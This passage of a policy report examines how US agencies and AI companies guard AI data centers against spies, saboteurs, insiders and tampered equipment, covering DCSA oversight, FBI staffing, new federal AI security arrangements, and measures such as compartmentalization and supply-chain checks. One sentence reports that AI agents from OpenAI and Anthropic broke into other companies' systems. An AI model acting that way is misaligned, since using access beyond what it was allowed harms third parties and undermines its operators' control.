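| Redding, typical year | 30,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 "credible" reports | 13 to 17% |
| Annual figures, fiscal 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 identified incidents | About 13% |

A change in definition could therefore shift the share by as much as it moved between the two years. Several reports may also describe the same incident. The percentages don't show how often foreign spies succeed, because an identified incident may be a failed attempt. They also don't show how often DCSA catches spies, because nobody can count unreported approaches.

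The figures are more useful as a description of what contractors notice. Attempts to exploit experts, through offers of consulting work, peer review or conference invitations, made up 28% of incidents. Email was the most common form of contact at 30%, followed by academic résumés at 15% and web forms at 14%. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* says résumés were the main method in the previous report. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of reporting and the Near East for 19%.

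Most of these approaches come from strangers who have to introduce themselves. An employee who has agreed to work for a foreign service won't report his own contacts with it, and suspicious contact reports are also unlikely to reveal a tampered controller. DCSA's totals could therefore fall in a year when insider and supply chain threats got worse.

### The 2024 warning about Russian sabotage

In November 2024 six US agencies, including the FBI and DCSA, warned defense companies that Russia was sabotaging their counterparts in Europe. Russian intelligence services were recruiting criminals and other go-betweens, according to *Safeguarding the U.S. Defense Industrial Base and Private Industry Against Sabotage*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The services sought to weaken support for Ukraine by attacking targets including military sites, defense companies,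 logistics facilities and utilities.

The agencies cited an arson attack on a Ukraine-linked business in London, for which British authorities had charged several people. They also cited 18 arrests in Poland over plots on behalf of Russia and Belarus. One of the fires there destroyed a large shopping mall in Warsaw. The immediate reason for the warning was concern about a Russian attempt to assassinate the head of a German arms maker, according to a New York Times report described in Security Management's *Intelligence Agencies Warn Defense Industrial Base of Russian Sabotage Operations*.

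The agencies told companies to get to know their local FBI and police contacts, hold exercises with them, protect their most important equipment in layers and check their suppliers. They also suggested keeping an "anomaly log" of odd events, because a tripped breaker matters more if it's the fourth. The warning signs included employees who seek access beyond their duties or bring in unauthorized cameras, tools or software.

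The evidence was stronger for hired outsiders than for insiders. The agencies wrote only that Russia "may also try" to recruit people inside defense companies. They described the danger to sites in the United States as a possibility and cited no sabotage of an American plant.

Any company, cleared or not, could use the advice. Companies were to call the private sector coordinator at their local FBI office if they suspected sabotage, and to report serious hacking to CISA. Cleared contractors also had to follow Part 117, but reporting was voluntary for everyone else.

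### Secrets and production lines

DCSA's program covers companies because of the secrets they handle, so it can leave out a site that is essential to the military but handles none. People who want AI data centers to have the security of defense plants often assume broader protection, in which the government guards every important defense plant against spies and saboteurs.

Many cleared sites don't hold classified material. About 5,000 of them, or 40% of the program, come under a DCSA center for lower-risk companies whose employees see it only at other sites, usually a government office or another contractor's facility. Such a site may be an ordinary office with a few cleared consultants.

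If a foundry that casts a missile part from unclassified drawings burned down, missile production might stop for a year. But unless the foundry needs access to classified information, Part 117 doesn't require it to vet its workers or run an insider threat program, and DCSA doesn't inspect it. Other defense officials may visit to check quality and delivery dates, and separate rules may require the foundry to protect sensitive unclassified files on its computers, but neither the visits nor those rules provide counterintelligence protection for the furnace.

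At plants that hold classified information, DCSA's inspectors mostly look for ways it could leak. GAO found that five categories made up 82% of the open weaknesses in DCSA's records in September 2025: procedures, training, access decisions, reporting, and information system security. A plant could do well in all five without guarding equipment such as its transformers.

The duty to report possible sabotage to the FBI is broader because it covers all of a cleared contractor's locations, but it helps only after someone notices something suspicious. A commercial AI data center is in much the same position as the foundry unless its owner does classified work there.

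### How well does the system work?

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a security review of each cleared contractor site every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal 2023 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) was responsible for reviewing 9,611 sites and completed 3,618 reviews, or 38%. It completed 4,634 in fiscal 2025, and at that pace reviewing every cleared site would take about two years and eight months.

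DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review is late. The agency's records for fiscal 2025 listed 815 security violations, most of which contractors had reported themselves. The most common were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. DCSA had closed about 70% of the violations by September 2025.

Staff shortages explain part of the gap. DCSA said in 2023 that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30% of cleared industry. It had 294 industrial security staff in the field at the time, and its preferred solution was to add 436 field staff and managers. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of its proposals. Officials there said DCSA had not tied its request closely enough to policy requirements. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal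 2025, and has been spending more than $1.2 billion a year on vetting people.

Pentagon officials are considering longer intervals between reviews, and may give the military services more of the work. Longer intervals would help DCSA meet its target without inspecting more sites. They may be reasonable for an office that keeps no secrets on site, but less so for a company working on a weapon that foreign spies want.

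Inspections can't catch every insider. Harold Martin, who worked for several contractors, held clearances throughout the roughly 20 years in which he took home huge quantities of classified material before his arrest in 2016. He did much of his work at government sites, so the agencies failed at least as much as his employers did. The two recent insider cases that ALXnow mentions, an Air National Guard leaker and a Defense Intelligence Agency employee accused of offering secrets abroad, also involved government personnel.

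The case of Aaron Alexis is a clearer example of a contractor failing to report a warning sign. In August 2013 his employer, a computer subcontractor, learned that he was hearing voices and believed people were following him. It withdrew his access for a few days, then restored it without reporting the episode, although it had a duty to report adverse information to the government. The next month he used his valid pass to enter the Washington Navy Yard, where he murdered 12 people. Navy investigators concluded that a proper report would have led to the suspension of his access.

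Clearances also take a long time. In late 2024, industry applicants waited an average of around eight months for a new top secret clearance, according to DCSA, which has since worked on its backlog. Employers lose good candidates during the wait, but pressure to speed up the checks is also risky. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private firm doing background checks for the government, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without a full quality review. Its parent company settled without admitting liability. USIS had worked on the background checks of both Alexis and Edward Snowden, although nobody has shown that a better check would have stopped either man. In July 2026, GAO was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to improve its oversight of vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

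Small suppliers get the least attention. The DCSA center for lower-risk sites had 11 civil servants and 47 contract staff in June 2025, or one person for every 86 sites. Regional DCSA staff criticized the center in all 12 of GAO's focus groups, and said companies were unhappy with how slowly it responded. The center conducted only 100 remote reviews in fiscal 2025, though DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 for the following year.

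Suppliers outside the clearance system can still hold valuable information. In 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data about undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network, The Washington Post reported. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten contractors with sensitive unclassified information and found that they did not consistently use required protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

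DCSA plans to extend its foreign ownership checks to all Defense Department contracts worth more than $5 million, according to DVIDS. The checks would then apply to many companies without clearances, and GAO reports that the agency has already hired staff partly for this work. The checks would not examine a supplier's employees, and the expansion would exclude smaller contracts, such as one for $2 million, even if the supplier is the only maker of a part the military needs.

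## What do the FBI and intelligence agencies do for AI facilities now?

No federal agency does for commercial AI data centers what DCSA does for cleared contractors. The FBI will investigate if the owner calls, and the intelligence agencies can pass on a warning if they have one. The Trump administration has added several arrangements since June 2026, but none requires an AI company to guard its buildings, vet its staff or check its suppliers.

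| Arrangement | Who leads it | What it can do | The FBI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships under NSPM-11 | The defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center | Offer companies intelligence, joint tests, and help with vetting and data center security | Its director received the memorandum, but no task names the bureau |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence | Study risks and recommend action to the president | Indirect, through the Justice Department |
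| Justice Department task force | The attorney general or two officials he chooses | Coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI | Sends a representative |
| The FBI's ordinary work | Headquarters and 56 field offices | Investigate, make arrests and warn companies | Leads |

### The offer to willing companies

Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and three sentences cover protecting AI companies. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

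The agencies may share threat intelligence with AI companies, work with them to test AI systems by attacking those systems, and do security research that the companies couldn't do alone. They may also help to vet staff, strengthen the physical and digital security of data centers, and give the kind of technical support that defense companies get.

Help with vetting would probably do the most against insiders. An AI company can check an applicant's degree and criminal record, but it has no way to find out that the consulting firm on his résumé is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which an agency might know. The technical support would help more against hackers. The NSA already offers defense companies free services such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites, but the filter won't detect a bribed technician.

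Trump's AI memorandum requires agencies to develop partnerships, but the kinds of help it lists are only things a partnership "may include", and all of them depend on available money. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) overstates this when it describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard advanced models and the data centers behind them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is closer to the text when it calls the partnerships an offer.

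The memorandum gives the FBI no assignment here, which is strange because the FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. The Department of Homeland Security isn't in charge of the partnerships either, although its advisers visit privately owned sites and assess their physical security. The drafters may have assumed that both would carry on with their usual work, and nothing in the memorandum stops them. But an understaffed agency tends to do what it has been ordered to do by a certain date, and the FBI has no such order.

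The 120-day deadline passed on October 3, 2026. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies, and it provides for a classified annex, so public announcements are a poor guide to how many partnerships exist. The agencies had the same deadline for a strategy on basic AI security practices for the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government that do national security work. Owners of commercial campuses could adopt these practices but don't have to.

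Companies' willingness to cooperate depends partly on their relationship with the government. Anthropic fell out with the government in 2026 after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump's tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). Such a company might hesitate to give the Pentagon a list of its employees or its building plans. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes including sharing threat intelligence, so a company could lose its military business and still get warnings about spies.

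### The memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. Both consist mainly of instructions to the government. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists broader aims for the Biden memorandum, including safe AI development and international governance.

The Biden White House said that the memorandum made rivals' operations against the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. The memorandum also directed agencies to give AI developers timely information about hackers and spies. The Director of National Intelligence, working with the Justice Department and others, had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the ways foreign actors could disrupt them. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

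NSPM-11 instead directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information about foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. Assessing how good a rival's models are is different from finding out which American engineer the rival is trying to recruit. The older priority could survive in the classified annex or in the government's secret list of intelligence priorities. NSPM-11 goes further in the practical help it offers, adding vetting and the physical security of data centers.

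### The June 2 order and who tests the models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing how well the most advanced AI models can hack, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). These assessments don't show whether someone could steal a model or sabotage the data center it runs in, but the order matters to data centers because it changed which officials AI companies have to deal with.

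Until then, AI companies had mostly worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The order was a victory for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted more emphasis on security. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort."

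Reuters reported that by August 6 the administration still hadn't released details of how the tests would work, and that only a few models would go through them. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Democratic senator Ron Wyden and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon both blamed the weak response on the president's ties to the industry.

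AI analysts think companies may worry that national security officials will find a model risky and slow its release. That worry would give companies a reason to be careful about what else they tell those officials. For example, a company about to launch a model may not want to mention that it has just caught an employee copying files.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred name for AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's other job, as director of national intelligence, could help the force because he can ask every intelligence agency what it knows about threats to AI companies.

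The task force first met on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, so its work should end in mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the one on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, leads the one on critical infrastructure, though his agency normally manages the federal workforce. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, leads a study of AI risks. A working group will oversee the voluntary accord on self-policing that AI companies signed in September.

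Michael's committee could make the most difference to data centers. It is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing media accounts of the force's charter, adds that it will consider whether the law should require companies to report such incidents. A reporting requirement would help address the American Security Project's complaint that operators rarely disclose intrusions. But the incidents named all involve computers or models. Unless "other issues" is read broadly, a company could still choose not to report a guard who took a bribe or a pump controller that behaved oddly.

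After the first meeting, Clayton publicly called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He cited the OpenAI recording case as evidence of how far people will go, but didn't say that a state was behind it. He also described digital infrastructure as critical infrastructure, which is a reasonable opinion but doesn't make AI data centers a critical infrastructure sector.

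So far the force has assigned work and started a study. It can't punish anyone, and Clayton has said enforcement will be up to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Two House Democrats have criticized it. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or good publicity. The report due in February should show whether Gottheimer's doubt was fair. Trahan's objection will stand whatever the report contains, because a later president could drop the recommendations as easily as Trump dropped the 2024 memorandum.

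### Two Justice Department bodies

In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep advanced technology away from hostile states. It included the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices, according to STL.News' *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. It worked mainly on violations of export law, used intelligence to build cases and was supposed to form partnerships with companies. Mondaq's *DOJ Indicts Chinese National For Stealing Google LLC Trade Secrets* notes that the strike force coordinated the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding. The New York Times has reported that the strike force no longer exists.

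On November 5, 2026, the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created by memorandum on October 13. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* gives its six functions:

- organizing the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI
- making sure that different offices don't get in one another's way
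- recommending which offenses to pursue first
- dealing with Clayton's force and other agencies on the department's behalf
- taking over an earlier AI task force and coordinating civil lawsuits that the government itself brings
- writing guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance measures, and advising on new laws

The FBI and the National Security Division, which handles espionage cases, each send a representative to the Justice Department's task force on AI misuse. If the task force asks, prosecutors are supposed to tell it when they open an investigation and before they seek charges or settle a matter. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says they can skip this step in an emergency, for instance if evidence might disappear, and that the process isn't meant to slow cases down.

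The earlier task force, created in January 2026, had the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The new body has taken over its staff and open matters, so some of the lawyers now assigned to AI crime were hired or chosen to challenge state laws.

A coordinating body can still help by linking cases. It may notice, for example, that the same foreign recruiter appears in cases in California and Virginia. But prosecutors usually get involved late, as they did with Ding, and more coordination in Washington would not have made Google notice him sooner. The new task force also covers fraud and any other unlawful use of AI, whereas the strike force concentrated on keeping technology from hostile states.

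### What happens when a company calls

A company that suspects a spy or saboteur can call its local FBI field office, where an agent acts as the contact for businesses. The company doesn't need a security clearance or a government contract. The bureau can evidently act quickly when a company brings it video and a device, since it arrested Alfozan within days.

The FBI's best-known outreach programs are for businesses in general. One of them, InfraGard, lets the bureau exchange information with people who work in critical infrastructure. In 2022 a hacker posing as the chief executive of a financial company got the FBI to accept him as a member, then offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale. A network for sharing warnings about AI data centers would need better vetting, because a foreign intelligence service could use its membership list to choose whom to approach.

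The clearest commitments concern hacking. A presidential directive makes the FBI the lead agency for responding to significant cyber incidents, which means collecting evidence and finding others whom the same attacker has targeted. The bureau's cyber strategy of September 2026 aims to share intelligence urgently and reach victims quickly. Agencies can also act against hackers in ways that no company may. In early 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a court order to remove Chinese malware from hundreds of privately owned routers in the United States. Hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been using the routers to hide their intrusions into American infrastructure. The cyber strategy covers only computers, though, and there is no equivalent procedure for examining a suspicious transformer.

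Agencies also write general warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* describes leaked documents from federal and local authorities. In one, a regional intelligence center in Western Pennsylvania says that foreign states, criminals and extremists "may target" data centers and could use front companies to get access. Such a warning may help a police chief who is new to the subject, but it gives the owner of a particular site little to act on.

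If someone physically attacks an AI data center, local police will arrive before the FBI. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a commentary by a former police and national security official, points out that the responding officer will probably come from a few miles away and may not know what the building is for. It recommends that police and owners settle in advance who can let officers in, which services depend on the site and how to share information without compromising an investigation. These arrangements are inexpensive, and they have become more urgent because on October 8 a Ukrainian drone strike started a fire at a Russian data center that housed two of the technology company Yandex's AI supercomputers, and operations there stopped.

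### How much counterintelligence can the FBI do?

Patel called protecting AI one of the FBI's highest counterintelligence priorities, but NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) suggests that counterintelligence itself has become a much lower priority. Five people familiar with the matter said that in many of the 56 field offices, counterintelligence squads had filled only 50 to 60% of their positions. Several offices had halved the number of squads.

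Nobody seems to have ordered the cuts. According to NPR's sources, the bureau's leaders want people working on violent crime and immigration, so field offices reassign agents and analysts to that work and don't fill their old positions. Some headquarters analysts who worked on foreign spies switched to other subjects when Patel sent them to the field. Patel and his team also fired experienced people, including five agents and a supervisor who worked on Iranian threats, days before the war with Iran began.

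An FBI spokesperson called the account "false" and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. That figure includes staff from other agencies and from state and local police, so it could be correct even if half the desks in some FBI squads are empty. NPR's sources are anonymous and may have grievances, but their account fits the other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from Patel's budget testimony for fiscal 2027, in which he listed the FBI's priorities as crushing violent crime, defending the homeland, rebuilding public trust and ensuring accountability within the bureau. Counterintelligence presumably comes under defending the homeland. He also asked for $19 million to help prevent insider threats, but that request appears alongside others for training and stopping leaks, so it probably concerns the FBI's own employees.

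The Bulwark reports that the White House proposed cutting the FBI's budget by more than $500 million, and that Patel has reassigned nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement. The reassignment figure comes from data that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, obtained from the bureau. The proposed cut is probably for fiscal 2026, which would explain why Patel mentioned increases in his testimony for the following year.

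The reassignments have probably done more harm than the departures. The FBI has about 650 fewer agents than in January 2025, a drop of roughly 5%. A director could send the reassigned agents back within weeks, but replacing the experience of those who left will take much longer, because building a source can take years.

Counterintelligence also takes a lot of people. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that watching one suspected Russian spy is a round-the-clock job. Filling one position for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so keeping a five-person surveillance team on duty takes 21. In 2022 the FBI had over 2,000 investigations of Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. It can watch only a few of those suspects this closely, even when every squad is fully staffed.

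The shortage matters most to an AI company when it has nothing to report, such as when a foreign service is secretly paying one of its engineers. NPR's sources say the loss of analysts has made it harder to open investigations and to interpret the evidence afterward.

The FBI answers its critics by pointing to arrests and expulsions. Patel posted a video in July that said counterintelligence arrests rose by 53% and the bureau got 62 Chinese spies expelled in 2026 alone, an increase of 933%, according to ABC Color's *EEUU "neutralizó" a 113 espías activos y expulsó a 62 efectivos chinos* (2026). That increase implies an earlier figure of six. Expelling 62 spies would be a real achievement, but no outsider has confirmed the number. Patel has also told Congress that his FBI has arrested more spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than any before it, a claim that NPR couldn't verify.

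Arrests are a weak measure anyway, since some of the best results never reach a court. Harding would rather know how many networks the FBI has exposed and shut down. The bureau still brings serious cases. In September 2026, prosecutors charged five suspected Russian intelligence operatives with planning attacks in Europe and the United States, including an assassination in Washington. Two years earlier, the agencies had warned defense companies only that such attacks were possible on American soil.

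Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). NPR's staffing figures support this broader complaint. None of the published figures shows how many agents work on AI companies, the number that would best test Patel's statement.

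### The companies' own spy catchers

AI companies are hiring their own counterintelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Reuters compiled the figures from the records of Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The figures count everyone hired, including anyone who has since left, and some of those hired may mostly track hackers.

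Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, so Anthropic's 33 hires cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year in salaries. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate of what a one-gigawatt data center costs its owner in a day. The hiring therefore looks sensible even if the new staff prevent only a very rare disaster. The comparison also suggests that money isn't the main limit on hiring. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that too few people have the right experience.

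Many of the people with that experience come from government. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisers include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. A former FBI agent at an AI company knows whom to call at the bureau and what evidence it will want, but the agent's move may leave the bureau with one fewer person to respond.

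Company staff can search rooms, review door and login records, question employees and teach executives to recognize a spy's approach. Eric O'Neill, who used to catch spies for the FBI, says these approaches rarely start with a request for secrets. They may begin at a conference or on a dating app, and the signs include persistent questions about the business and a relationship that moves unusually fast. He also advises companies to give other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen.

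His advice followed reports that a technology company's chief executive lost his job after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. According to the reports that Ma summarizes, surveillance revealed that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. The company's board is investigating but doesn't believe that anyone compromised company or national secrets. If the officials are right, the important evidence came from surveillance that the company's staff could not have carried out.

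The FBI and a company's security team therefore need each other, but little obliges them to cooperate. A company may stay silent about an employee to avoid bad publicity or alarming investors. The FBI may keep an investigation secret from the company to avoid alerting the suspect. It may also hold a warning that it can share only with people who have clearances. A company that hires a former intelligence officer may still be unable to receive that warning, because a clearance doesn't carry over to a private job unless the government agrees that the new work requires it.

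## How can an insider or a tampered part be stopped or noticed?

The operator, the company that runs the data center, is responsible for most of this work. Limits on access make an attack harder, records and inspections make it easier to notice, and spares and tested backups make it possible to repair the damage.

### Fewer people with access

Giving fewer people access leaves fewer who can misuse it and fewer passwords for an outsider to steal. An operator can guard against theft by limiting who can read a model's weights, but to guard against sabotage it has to limit who can change things, such as the chillers' settings or the queue of training jobs. If ByteDance's account is right, its intern needed only permission to use the same machines as his colleagues to ruin their work, not access to any secrets.

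Access should also expire. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of model weights, describes giving administrators special powers only for a stated task and removing them automatically afterward. An operator can likewise open a supplier's remote connection for a booked repair and close it when the job ends.

Access limits make people wait, especially an engineer who needs a new permission at three in the morning. The limits usually fail gradually, as people change jobs and keep their old permissions, or managers approve requests without reading them. A very short list of approved people also leaves few who can step in when someone is ill. The limits can't exclude people who need access to do their jobs, such as the technician who runs the pumps.

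### Dividing knowledge among teams

RAND's follow-up concerns "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. They are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. The main remedy is compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their job requires, so that a spy who gets hired can take only one team's secrets.

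Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection, each meant to stop one of RAND's five classes of attacker. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how another team's secret, cheaper training method depends on that data.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How Chen gets her answer | Some other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
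| 1 | Amateurs | She reads the full method in a repository open to every employee | Monitoring of laptops and networks |
| 2 | Lone professionals | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Security training, prompt removal of access when people leave |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the method, and a monitored channel logs the transfer | Insider threat program, no personal devices, review of outside software |
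| 4 | Standard state operations | Two people approve the summary, and a hidden mark identifies her copy | Key systems cut off from the internet, travel rules, forced vacations |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | She doesn't know who works on the method, so her request goes through an administrative office and two people move the answer on a physical device | Government-style vetting, no remote work, perhaps housing on site |

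Chen might lose a day at level 2, but at level 5 she might stop asking, and the company would lose whatever she would have discovered. RAND judges that the first two levels add little burden, that level 3 causes noticeable delays, and that levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works. These judgments draw on 20 experts rather than measurements, and only one of the experts listed AI research as a specialty. The experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

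In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) says the strict compartments typical of government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Her view is worth taking seriously because she co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make level 5 on RAND's security scale for model weights possible for American AI companies. She informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3.

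Secrets also leak between compartments when people talk, and an internal AI assistant with access to all the company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Dividing knowledge does little against sabotage, since a technician can wreck a pump without knowing how the company trains its models. It could make sabotage harder to diagnose if the engineer who sees strange results isn't allowed to see the change that caused them.

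### Two people for dangerous actions

A two-person rule is meant to stop a lone insider. If an engineer asks to copy the model weights to another site, or to change every chiller's settings at once, a second person must approve the request before it is carried out. To protect digital secrets, the operator can split an encryption key into shares held by different people, so that the key works only when a minimum number of them combine their shares.

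RAND's level 4 requires two people for access to the most sensitive secrets. An operator worried about sabotage also needs to require two people for actions such as deleting backups or sending new software to every server.

The delay is short if a second qualified person is on shift. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes just over four employees, so even at $250,000 each the rule would cost about $1 million a year, a small sum for a gigawatt campus. Emergencies are harder, because if a cooling loop fails at night, waiting for a second person's approval could do more damage than a saboteur would. Letting one person act alone in an emergency is reasonable as long as the system alerts others immediately and someone reviews the action the next day, which would make it hard for a saboteur to abuse the exception unnoticed.

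The two-person rule fails when the second person approves without looking, which is likely if she gets 40 routine requests a day, so it works best when limited to a few actions that could do great harm. It also fails when two insiders cooperate or a manager orders a subordinate to sign, and it can't stop a tampered controller from opening a valve by itself.

### Recording what people do

Records rarely stop anyone, but they can show who did what and which changes need to be reversed. After a suspicious outage, a reliable list of changed settings could save engineers days of guessing.

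An insider with an administrator's powers may be able to edit the log, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest storing the most important records on media that nobody can overwrite. They also suggest planting slightly different versions of a sensitive document so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Forced vacations and job rotation can expose misconduct because a replacement may notice something the usual operator has been hiding.

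Logging barely slows staff down, but rotating them between jobs does, because the replacement knows the equipment less well. The main weakness of logs is that they show which badge or account was used, not who used it. Prosecutors said another Google employee scanned Linwei Ding's badge, so door records showed Ding in the office while he was in China. Logs also help only once someone reads them, and a large company produces far more than its staff can read.

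### Checking parts on arrival and in use

Provenance records, firmware signatures and sampling can each catch some tampered parts, but none can prove that a part is safe.

A provenance record lists who made a part and who has handled it since. It might reveal that a controller spent two weeks at an unexplained address. It can't show what an employee did inside an approved factory, and a forger can attach a genuine record to a different part. A software bill of materials similarly lists the components inside a program. It doesn't show that they are harmless, but when someone discovers a bad one, as Andres Freund did with XZ Utils, the owner can use the list to quickly find the machines that run it.

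A firmware signature lets a device check new firmware before running it. A valid signature proves that someone with the maker's secret key approved this exact version and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the maker's programmers were honest or careful, or that hackers didn't alter the code before the maker signed it. The malicious SolarWinds updates, for example, carried the company's valid signature.

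RAND's level 4 adds a stronger test for critical software, in which independent experts build the program from its source code and compare the result with the version the maker supplied. This can expose tampering during the build, which is when the SolarWinds hackers added their code, but not harmful code in the source itself.

Sampling, which means testing or taking apart some units from a delivery, works well against bulk tampering but poorly against a single altered unit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pump controllers contain a hidden radio. An inspector who opens 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. She would have to open about 260 to raise that to 95%. If an attacker altered only one controller, opening 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. If the factory altered all of them, opening one is enough. These odds assume that the inspector recognizes the tampering, and she could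 miss a change inside a chip.

Opening 260 controllers takes time and may ruin them, which is a serious problem for a company trying to finish a campus in under two years. A quicker precaution is to install new parts or software in one hall first and watch for unexpected radio signals, network connections or faults. This would limit the damage from an update like CrowdStrike's, but it wouldn't catch a part that behaves normally until a chosen date.

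RAND's experts thought even amateurs could carry out software supply chain attacks but would find it much harder to tamper with hardware. That supports checking software first, although only one of the 20 experts specialized in supply chain attacks.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a rare field trial, which screened 584 outside software packages used by a large multinational software company. The detector was set to catch 90% of malicious packages, and in earlier tests that setting had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. It raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, about 1.2 a day, few enough for an engineer to review in minutes. But none of the packages was under attack, so the trial couldn't show whether the detector would catch an attack. The reported 97% accuracy doesn't show this either, since a program that approved every package would have scored 100%.

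### Spares and tested copies

Spares and saved copies help with repairs whether the damage came from an insider, a tampered part or a drone. They cost money and take up storage space, and testing them takes staff and machines away from other work.

A backup copy is useful only if it predates the damage and someone has tested it by restoring it on clean machines. Suppose an operator saves a model in training every day and keeps each copy for two weeks, but nobody notices for three weeks that an insider has corrupted the training data. Every copy would then contain the damage. The operator could recover from an older copy kept offline, but would have to repeat at least three weeks of work. That would cost about $480 million at a gigawatt campus, based on Epoch AI's figures.

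Spare parts from the same batch as the faulty ones can fail in a similar way. Buying some from a second maker helps, though technicians then have to learn two systems and keep both up to date.

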